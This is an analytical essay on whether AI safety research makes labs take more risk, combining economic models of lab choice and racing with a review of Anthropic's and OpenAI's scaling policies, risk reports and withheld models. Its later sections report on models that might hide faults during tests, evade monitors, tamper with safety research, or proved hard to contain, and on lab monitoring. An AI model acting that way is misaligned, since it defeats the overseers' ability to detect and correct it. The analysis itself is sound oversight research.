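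### The lab's choice

The lab takes the existing amount of safety work, *S*, as given and chooses a level of capability, *C*, which covers both how able the system is and how widely the lab deploys it. The most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe has *C* = 0. Above that level, the probability of survival is e^(−*C*/*S*), which falls as capability increases and rises with more safety work.

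The lab values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at *C* + *k*. Here *k* is the value of life without the system, compared with the catastrophe. The lab therefore maximises

expected utility = e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

A small increase in capability raises the second factor by a proportion of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the first by a proportion of 1/*S*. The lab stops where the two are equal, which gives

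*C* = *S* − *k*, or 0 if *S* is below *k*

and, once *S* exceeds *k*,

probability of survival = e^(−(1 − *k*/*S*))

The table uses *k* = 1. In the last two columns, the lab cannot go above a capability of 3.

| Safety work | Capability, no cap | Survival, no cap | Capability, cap of 3 | Survival, cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
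| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.86 |

Without a cap, survival falls as safety work increases. When safety work doubles from 2 to 4, the lab doubles *C* + *k*, also from 2 to 4. Because *k* stays at 1, capability triples from 1 to 3. Survival would have risen to 0.78 if capability had stayed at 1, but it falls to 0.47. The compensation share is about 1.8.

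The lab's choice makes sense by its own standards, because its expected utility rises from 1.21 to 1.89. Whether the outcome is bad for everyone else depends on how much they gain from the system and how much they lose in a catastrophe, and the lab has no reason to count most of those losses.

The result depends on *k*. If the lab considers life without the system as bad as the catastrophe, *k* is 0 and the chance of survival is always 0.37, a full offset like the one Wilde predicted for drivers. If it considers life without the system worse than the catastrophe, safety work raises the chance of survival, but only because the lab was already taking extreme risks. Trammell considers a positive *k* the typical case, which seems right.

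### Why survival falls and then recovers

When capability is capped at 3, survival falls until safety work reaches 4, as the lab converts each gain in safety into capability. Survival then rises, because the lab can't add more capability and so keeps all of any further gain in safety. But getting survival back to 0.61 takes three times as much safety work as the lab had when survival was first at that level.

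The cap could be a legal limit or the point at which further capability is not worth pursuing. Aviation is an example of the second. Early safety improvements led to more crashes by making flight popular, since nobody would fly if aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

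The sharp turn at 4 is artificial. As a lab approaches the most capability it could want, getting a little more benefit probably requires a much more powerful, and so much more dangerous, system. The lab would therefore stop slightly short of its maximum, and further safety work would still lead it to go a little closer.

A lab may also misjudge how safe its system is. Suppose it always thinks twice as much safety work has been done as really has. It then chooses *C* = 2*S* − *k*, so with *S* = 2 it picks a capability of 3 instead of 1, and survival is 0.22 instead of 0.61. With capability capped at 3, this is the lowest point of the U. Survival there is lower than at a well-informed lab's lowest point, and the low point comes at less safety work. Once safety work reaches 4, the mistake makes no difference, because a well-informed lab would be at the cap too.

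Overestimating the benefit of each *addition* to safety work is worse. If the lab believes that doubling safety work makes a system four times as safe, it responds to an increase in safety work from 2 to 4 by raising uncapped capability from 3 to 15, and survival drops from 0.22 to 0.02. If the lab underestimates the benefit of additions enough, survival barely falls.

Accurate evaluations can therefore lower or raise risk, depending on whether the lab had overestimated or underestimated *S*. A lab that believes *S* is 4 and learns that it is only 2 cuts capability from 3 to 1, which raises survival from 0.22 to 0.61. A lab that believes *S* is 2 and learns that it is 4 raises capability from 1 to 3, and survival falls from 0.78 to 0.47.

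### What the model leaves out

The lab in the model responds fully to safety work that is already finished. If it had fixed its plans before that work was done, the work would only have made its system safer. Real labs respond with a delay, so survival could be 0.78 for months or years before the lab's next system brings it down to 0.47. The delay would also make the compensation hard to measure.

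The lab in the model does no safety work of its own. A real lab might do less safety work when outsiders do more, which would cancel part of the safety gain without any increase in capability. It could also do more. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a reasonable but rushed developer that weighs safety against usefulness, and suggests that capability research can make such a developer willing to give up more usefulness for safety.

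The formula for survival matters less than it may seem, but it can change the result. With a survival probability of 1 − *C*²/*S* and *k* = 0, the lab again offsets the whole safety gain, and survival stays at two thirds. Trammell also suggests *S*/(*C* + *S*), which gives an absurd result without a cap on capability, since the lab wants none when *S* is below *k* and an unlimited amount when *S* is above it. The backfire requires safety work that helps powerful systems at least as much as modest ones, and a lab that has been holding back on capability.

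### Are labs holding back?

The main objection to applying the model to AI is that labs are not limiting capability for the sake of safety. If a lab already builds the most capable system it can, a safety gain cannot lead it to build a more capable one, so safety work still reduces risk. The people who raised this objection thought it plausible that labs would never show meaningful restraint. They added that much technical safety work helps developers agree on how large the risks are, which makes it less likely that one developer who sees no danger will go ahead while the others wait.

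Trammell largely accepted this as a description of 2024. He did not claim that compensation was a large effect in AI, and he thought safety concerns did little to limit capability at the time. But he expected this to change once labs could build systems with enormous benefits if they worked and large risks if they did not. A lab would then have a strong reason to stop well short of the most capable system it could build, and each gain in safety would move it closer to that limit.

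By late 2026 there were signs of such a change. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities, to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. The heads of several rival companies supported the idea, and more than 1,300 people signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown.

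However, a lab that asks for a common slowdown may itself be moving faster than it would like because its rivals are. On 29 September, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord has no penalties and does not limit the pace of development.

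The objection therefore still seems mostly right about the speed of development. It is weaker for releases, because *C* also covers how widely a lab deploys a system. A lab that withholds a finished model after a bad test result is holding back in the model's sense, even if it is training the next one as fast as it can. The objection would weaken further if labs agreed to slow down and move only as fast as safety research allowed. Any overestimate of that research's progress would then directly increase risk.

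A lab's restraint may also depend on what its rivals do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* concludes that developers may neglect safety even when they do not underestimate the risk, because competition changes what they gain by taking it.

### Several labs in a race

Competition gives a lab a further reason to turn safety gains into capability, because its rivals can do the same. Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and three colleagues studied this in their 2022 safety-performance tradeoff model. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model with a curve showing the best performance available at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so a system with the same performance is safer. But each company can also use the breakthrough to build a riskier, more capable system to beat its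 rivals, which can cancel the whole safety gain.

A simplified contest in Trammell's notation shows how. Suppose two labs compete for a fixed prize. Each lab's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability, and the chance of survival is e^(−combined capability/*S*), where *S* is the level of safety. When both labs have capability *C*, adding a little more raises a lab's chance of winning at a proportional rate of 1/(2*C*) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. These effects balance at *C* = *S*/2, so both labs choose that level. Their combined capability then equals *S*, so the chance of survival is 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. Both would be better off if they halved their capability together, because their chances of winning would stay the same and the chance of survival would rise to 0.61.

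Now suppose neither lab can go above a capability of 3, which Trager and colleagues would call the performance boundary. Raising safety work from 2 to 4, or from 4 to 6, still does not improve survival. Both labs reach the boundary when safety work is at 6, and further safety work then raises survival, to 0.61 at 12 and 0.78 at 24.

So in a race, small gains are usually wasted rather than harmful. Modeling Cooperation says a gain can increase total risk only if it works at all levels of performance and a particular formula decides who wins, which it considers highly unlikely in practice. Large gains reduce risk because they take labs past the boundary. The model also implies that safety research is most useful when companies care little about safety, because they are already at the boundary. The model leaves out the possibility that a breakthrough could tempt researchers to push the boundary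 outwards.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each lab divide its computing power between safety and performance. Higher performance also makes safety harder to achieve. They write a lab's safety as

*s* = *A* × *X*_s^α × *p*^(−θ), with performance *p* = *B* × *X*_p^β

where *X*_s and *X*_p are the computing power spent on safety and performance, *A* and *B* measure how productive that spending is, and θ measures how much performance hurts safety. The odds of avoiding a disaster are *s* to 1.

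If a lab quadruples both kinds of spending, *s* changes by a factor of 4^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, *s* rises by about 40% if θ is 0.5 but halves if θ is 2. Cheaper computing power therefore makes identical labs less safe when θ is greater than α/β.

*Safety and performance with competing managers* uses a simpler version in which performance does not affect safety. When safety spending becomes more productive, both safety and performance rise, so the labs use only part of the gain to compete. When performance spending becomes more productive, only performance rises, because a lab that put its savings into safety would protect its rivals as much as itself while falling behind them.

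Jensen and colleagues also find that a modest subsidy for one lab's computing power can lower overall safety, even if that lab is somewhat more careful than its rival. A very large subsidy raises safety, because the rival can no longer compete and the leader can be careful without losing. But this result assumes that labs value capability only as a way to win. The lab in Trammell's model wants capability for its own sake, so removing its rivals would not make it stop pursuing capability. Jensen and colleagues' findings also come from solving their model numerically for many sets of values, not from a proof.

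Fudenberg and Koh add a different kind of backfire. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate *g*, where a firm's top speed is 1. Disaster can strike only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold. If the risk there is a constant λ, the firms can sustain a safe pace only when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers that profit. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the cutoff is 0.5. With λ at 0.8, the firms can keep to the threshold indefinitely and face no risk. If someone halves λ to 0.4, they can no longer do this, because either firm would gain by racing. If both then race forever, disaster is certain to happen eventually.

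If safety research instead raises *g* to 0.9, the cutoff falls to 0.1 and firms keep to the safe pace even with λ at 0.4. In this model, safety work can start a race if it makes recklessness less dangerous, but it helps prevent one if it lets firms advance safely. Being able to see each other's unreleased models also helps prevent a race, because a firm that can race in secret can build a lead before its rival responds.

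### Does safety work only postpone failure?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that labs respond to safety. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so giving it to her would only make the fall worse.

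Their argument about AI has four premises. The first is that a serious safety failure, defined as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to occur. The second is that the more powerful AI is at the first failure, the worse the expected outcome. The third is that safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure. The fourth is that people should not do what they expect to make things worse. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not become more dangerous.

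Much depends on what happens after the first failure. Suppose AI's power grows by one unit a year and a failure does damage equal to the power at the time. The table shows the expected damage for four failure rates.

| Failures per year | First failure, whenever it comes | First failure, if the danger ends after 20 years | All failures over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 4.5 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.9 | 20 |
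| 0.05 | 20 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 3.1 | 4 |

The second column follows the argument exactly, and expected damage rises steadily as safety improves. In the third, people may get through the dangerous period without any failure. Halving the failure rate still increases the expected damage, but cutting it by more than about 80% reduces it. The last column counts every failure, and even small safety improvements reduce the expected damage. The argument is therefore strongest if only one failure can happen, either because it destroys everything or because a small, early disaster would persuade people to stop.

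Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply, including one from optimists, who deny that failure is certain because safety could improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures always depend on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve while causing damage takes no precision, and that even a brief period in which danger outpaces safety could be disastrous. These are reasons to doubt that safety will be perfect, but they do not establish that failure is certain. The third column shows that imperfect safety can be enough if the danger eventually passes.

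Holists object to judging safety by the first failure alone. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. That does not follow when safety also reduces the number of falls, as the last column shows. Cappelen and colleagues concede that the calculation becomes complicated if catastrophe is coming anyway and safety could prevent smaller disasters earlier.

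The third reply is to limit the damage, as a net under the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures of this kind, such as antivirals against a virus that an AI system is about to spread, as long as they do not encourage faster development. They also concede that fixing handles to the rock could be a good idea, because the climber could climb higher and still be hurt less.

Online readers of Cappelen and colleagues made two further objections. The first was that the paper overlooks a central proposal of people who worry about AI catastrophe, which is to pause AI development instead of making it safer to continue. The second was that developers are rushing ahead without any promising method of making AI safe. If developers will go ahead with or without safety measures, the third premise fails. This second point repeats the restraint objection, which is probably the most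 serious problem for the argument as applied to today's labs.

### Choosing safety work and caps

In Trammell's model, the safest kind of safety work protects the system that a lab was going to build anyway without making more powerful ones safer. Suppose safety work is at 2 and the lab has chosen a capability of 1. A new filter halves the danger of systems up to that level but does nothing for stronger ones, so the lab has no reason to go further. The probability of survival rises from 0.61 to 0.78. A technique that halved the danger at every level would lower it to 0.47. In Trager and colleagues' model, too, safety insights that do not scale with performance reduce risk. However, such work soon goes out of date if labs move on to stronger systems for other reasons.

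The outcome also depends on whose resources the safety work uses. In Trammell's model, outsiders provide the safety work and the lab gives up nothing for it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) considers a lab that has to run safety research on the same computers as its other work. When safety research takes computing power from capability research, the frontier advances more slowly, and safety knowledge has more time to build up before each new level of capability.

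Whether a cap preserves a safety gain depends on what it limits. The next table again starts from safety work of 2 and compares three cases: no rule, a minimum survival of 0.61, and a maximum capability of 1.

| Safety work | No rule | Limit on risk | Limit on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Capability 1, survival 0.61 | Capability 1, survival 0.61 | Capability 1, survival 0.61 |
| 4 | Capability 3, survival 0.47 | Capability 2, survival 0.61 | Capability 1, survival 0.78 |
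| 10 | Capability 9, survival 0.41 | Capability 5, survival 0.61 | Capability 1, survival 0.90 |

The limit on risk prevents a safety gain from backfiring, but the lab still turns the whole gain into capability, just as a trained agent uses up a fixed safety budget. Under the limit on capability, the whole gain goes to safety, but whatever good a stronger system would have done is lost.

A limit on risk also depends on an estimate of the risk. The AI Futures Project has proposed a monthly cap on each company's existential risk, such as 1%, as judged by outside assessors. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody knows how productive safety research is. If the assessors in the example thought safety work was twice as effective as it is, their limit would allow a true survival probability of 0.37. A limit on capability would not depend on that estimate, though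 regulators would still need a way to measure capability.

Gan's racing model gives a rough sense of how much limiting capability research could add to safety work. In its scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Making every lab raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers that chance to 53.6%. A common limit on capability research lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4.1%. The scenario is illustrative and the 75% is an assumption, so the ranking of the policies is more informative than the exact percentages. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, the risk falls much less, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

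## What labs' policies and release decisions show

A lab that used safety gains to pursue more capability would leave evidence of this in its safety policy, model reports and decisions to release or withhold models. In these records, labs often state how much safety margin they thought they had and why they took the next step, so readers can judge whether spare margin, competition or new evidence best explains the decision.

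Most of this evidence concerns Anthropic, because it publishes its policy changes and some of its own lapses. Labs that disclose less may have behaved better or worse.

### The buffer in Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls it the first frontier safety framework. The policy consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3, for example, covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons.

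The policy also required a margin below each threshold. Anthropic had to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. The tests were supposed to ensure that a model that passed would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Anthropic could then scale the model up fourfold, and at the next test the model would still need about 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the threshold.

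In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not fully kept to these rules. It had finished its latest tests three days late, and some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that each lapse posed minimal risk.

Version 2 of the policy, published at the same time, extended the three-month interval to six months and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further progress would affect a model's abilities. Anthropic said the short interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. It also thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer.

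Both reasons are plausible, and a delay of three days hardly matters. The missing buffer is more serious, because Anthropic did not know how much further it could scale its models. Anthropic argued that the risk was minimal "at present" because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and said it might need quantitative predictions later. This is probably the closest evidence in the public record of a lab relaxing a rule because it believed it had a safety margin. But Anthropic might have dropped the buffer anyway, since it had no reliable way to measure one.

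Version 2 also moved the limit for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. This ability would have triggered ASL-3 under the first policy, but version 2 required only further tests and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic had decided that the level of ability it first chose did not require ASL-3. That may well be right, but the change gave Anthropic more margin without making any model safer.

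### Stricter safeguards in May 2025

Version 2 was stricter in one respect, because Anthropic now had to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. In May 2025 it could not do this for a new model, Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need ASL-3 safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out, so it released the model with them. The safeguards included filters to block dangerous chemical and biological content and stronger protection against theft of the model.

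Anthropic (2026) later described such cases as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not argue that the risk was low. But passing didn't prove that the risk was high, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models existed before the studies ended.

This decision is the best counterexample to the idea that labs use up any margin they can claim. Anthropic could have cited the ambiguous results as a reason to keep its ordinary safeguards, but it did not. The decision also contradicts the prediction that a lab close to its limit will become reckless. The measured margin still affected the decision, because Anthropic's policy would have let it keep the ordinary safeguards if it had shown that the model was well below the threshold.

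It was also not a very hard test of Anthropic's restraint, since the company described the cost of the safeguards as reasonable. In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. Under version 2.1, ASL-3 security had to stop sophisticated insiders unless they were working for a state. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, removed the requirement to stop any sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, not from a few employees stealing a model. That argument is reasonable, but the change made the standard easier to meet just when Anthropic needed to meet it.

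### Shorter tests at OpenAI

*The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its model GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. One person it quoted said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

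Competition explains OpenAI's shortened tests better than a visible safety margin does. Neither newspaper described a reassuring test result that led the company to shorten them. If OpenAI fixed GPT-4o's launch date before the tests began, the results can't have caused the hurry. Earlier releases that went well may still have made a week of testing seem long enough, but the reports provide no evidence about that.

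Time is also an imperfect measure of how thorough tests are. Thousands of automated tests run in a day might find more than a few people would in six months. But some questions take time to answer, as Anthropic found with its laboratory studies, and a lab that allows only days for testing has in effect decided not to wait for those answers.

### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It had promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund point out that this implied a pause whenever the safeguards weren't ready.

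In a February report, Anthropic rated the overall risk of sabotage by its own models "very low but not negligible". But its margin below one capability threshold was shrinking. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold for automated AI research, roughly the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that the model had crossed it. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had addressed the risk of such a model pursuing its own goals.

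Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, which applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The timing fits the scarcity hypothesis better than the slack hypothesis, because Anthropic loosened its rules as the limit came closer. But it might have made the same change with a larger margin, since a rewrite of this size must have begun well before 10 February.

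Anthropic's main argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also doubted that any company could meet the highest standards alone. RAND, a research organisation, had described the strongest level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

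Another of Anthropic's reasons, according to Williams and Freund, was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very burdensome safeguards or even a pause. A strict limit can therefore make the reported margin less accurate at any lab that measures its own margin. Anthropic's conduct in May 2025 shows that a lab does not always act on this incentive, but the burden of complying was modest then.

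It is unclear how binding the old commitment was. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. Williams and Freund agree that there was an escape clause, but note that many people thought the promise was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. They first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but came to prefer it to a promise that the company would not keep, partly because Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard.

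The change remains controversial. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an October exchange between a critic, Nathan Calvin, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin counted the lost commitment among several signs that Anthropic had become less cautious. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility and listed decisions that had cost the company money, including very strict biological filters and a delay to its Mythos model. Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up revenue for safety, but they don't replace a rule about when it must stop.

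### The version now in force

On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July, as current. The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of non-binding safety goals.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

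In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. In other cases, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

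A lead over rivals is another kind of slack. Anthropic promises to use it for safety, which is the opposite of what the slack hypothesis predicts. But the promise applies only when Anthropic is confident about its rivals' progress, and those rivals have good reason to hide it.

Version 3.4 also changed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic said the threshold was meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which had been hard to define. The change took effect a week before 15 July, the assessment date in Anthropic's next risk report.

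In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz expects labs to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously when a model seems dangerous but hasn't crossed a threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far, but he would prefer them to keep to their limits even when a limit seems wrong, because labs in a hurry will find reasons to make exceptions.

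### Clauses about competitors

Several labs have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if competitors do less. Anthropic's first policy allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, version 2 broadened the exception to any developer that had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 starts with more modest safeguards that Anthropic might raise, instead of demanding ones that it might lower.

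OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

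The labs have a reasonable case. If a criminal can get the same help from a competitor's model, strict filters at one lab prevent little harm and may drive customers to the less careful company. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, accepts that it is generally sensible to ask how much risk a model adds to what already exists, but doubts that other companies' models are a safe baseline. A lab can't easily measure a competitor's capabilities or safeguards, so it may wrongly conclude that it can relax its own safeguards.

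Some harms also grow with the number of users. Suppose lab A has 100 million users and causes 10 serious accidents per million users each year, while lab B has 10 million users and causes 20 per million. Together they cause 1,200 accidents a year. If lab A relaxes its safeguards to match lab B's, its accidents rise from 1,000 to 2,000 and the total to 2,200, even though lab A is no more dangerous per user than lab B.

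Safety standards could also erode gradually. Suppose every lab accepts a new model if it is no more than 5% riskier than the riskiest comparable model already on the market. Each release would seem to add little risk, but if each used the whole allowance, the risk would more than double after 15 releases. GovAI compares this to the fable of the frog in slowly heating water. Standards could also fall suddenly if one lab's decision led many others to lower their safeguards at once.

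A lab with a fixed limit gains margin by making its own models safer, but a competitor clause can give it margin because someone else's model is more dangerous. A lab that then takes more risk is acting more like the players in the race experiment, who chose unsafe development more often after their rival had done so. This is not risk compensation, because the lab takes more risk without any gain in safety.

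Anthropic's current policy partly protects against this. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. These rules make gradual erosion easier to see, but they set no limit on it.

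### From "very low" to "low"

In August 2026 Anthropic lowered its estimate of its own safety margin. Its *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating for catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that a model acts on goals or reasoning that its developers would reject. The first of several earlier assessments, a pilot report by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues in October 2025, called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". A later assessment, apparently from April 2026, kept "very low" but rated the risk higher than before.

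The report divides the risk according to whether the misalignment is already known and, if not, whether a model would show it widely or only in certain contexts. For each kind,

expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent

By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's claims about these factors pointed to a very low risk, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. New evidence and doubt explain the rating better than slack or competition do, because a company that wanted to justify taking more risk would be unlikely to reduce its reported margin.

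The change in rating had no obvious consequence, however, because Anthropic still considered the risk acceptable and continued to develop its models. Since "low" is not a number, outsiders can see that the margin shrank, but not whether the risk doubled or rose tenfold.

Anthropic also revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) explains that the company found one of its safeguards had not covered part of its operations for eleven months. During that time, its actual safety margin was smaller than the measured one.

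### Margins that depend on limited capabilities

In October, METR, the evaluation group that surveyed labs' safety policies, published a review of the misalignment rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

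The review was fairly brief, and the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Anthropic's argument also depends heavily on its models' limited capabilities. Its first claim is that the models probably can't do much harm covertly, because they are poor at hiding their actions and at complex reasoning they don't write down. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. He also questions Anthropic's confidence that it would notice misbehaviour, because it discovered its models' break-ins only when it searched old records after similar events at OpenAI.

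A margin of this kind shrinks as models improve, even if the lab changes nothing else. A model that is better at recognising tests can hide its faults during them. A more capable model can also do more damage if it misbehaves, especially if the lab gives it more access because it is useful, and it may be better at avoiding monitors. The table gives an invented example in which each of these changes is fairly modest.

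| | Chance of serious misalignment | Harm if it exists | Share that safeguards miss | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | 2% | 100 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Better model, same safeguards | 4% | 200 | 30% | 2.4 |
| Better model, safeguards that miss half as much | 4% | 200 | 15% | 1.2 |

Expected harm rises twelvefold with the same safeguards, and sixfold even if the lab doubles their effectiveness. The chance of misalignment doubles here because the tests detect less of it, so more remains after the lab corrects what it found.

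A lab might treat a "low" rating as a reason to put off work on monitoring. Even if the rating is accurate for the present model and the delay causes no harm for months, the lab could then have weak monitoring when it trains the first model that needs strong monitoring. Neither METR's review nor Anthropic's report shows that this has happened, but both describe a margin that Anthropic can't expect to keep.

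METR found signs of the same problem in automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic had kept its rating for this risk at "low" but was less confident in it, because its best tests had become too easy to distinguish between strong models.

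### Models that labs have held back

The August report describes Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic planned to use only internally. Anthropic judged it "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". On a test of how well a model could replace Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons for not releasing it, including that it might be too specialised to sell, that it might be too dangerous, or that Anthropic might not want to help other developers catch up.

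If Anthropic kept the model back because it was dangerous, it was leaving some of its possible capability unused for safety. If it wanted to keep a research advantage, the decision was part of the race between labs, because a model that helps build its successor can be more valuable inside the company than on the market.

By November, labs and their staff were talking more openly about safety as the reason for holding back models. On 24 November, *Axios* reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

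*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This stated reason is the opposite of using a safety margin to take more risk. The pause probably cost Anthropic a good deal of money, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item, cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had also activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy earlier in November.

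The pause weakens the objection that labs never hold back for safety, but only as it applies to releases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that halting AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

A model that is never released can still do harm. Withholding it keeps it away from criminals, but the misalignment that Anthropic rates in its risk reports is mainly a danger inside the company, where a model might tamper with safety research or with the training of its successors. Anthropic told *Axios* that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If a lab withholds a model from the public but gives it more work and access internally, the lab may exchange one risk for another, and outsiders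 would see only the decision to withhold the model.

### What the public record cannot show

None of these cases shows whether labs monitor their own models less after a clean test. Finding out would require knowing what share of the models' actions a lab checked before and after the result, and how many planted failures its reviewers and automated monitors caught.

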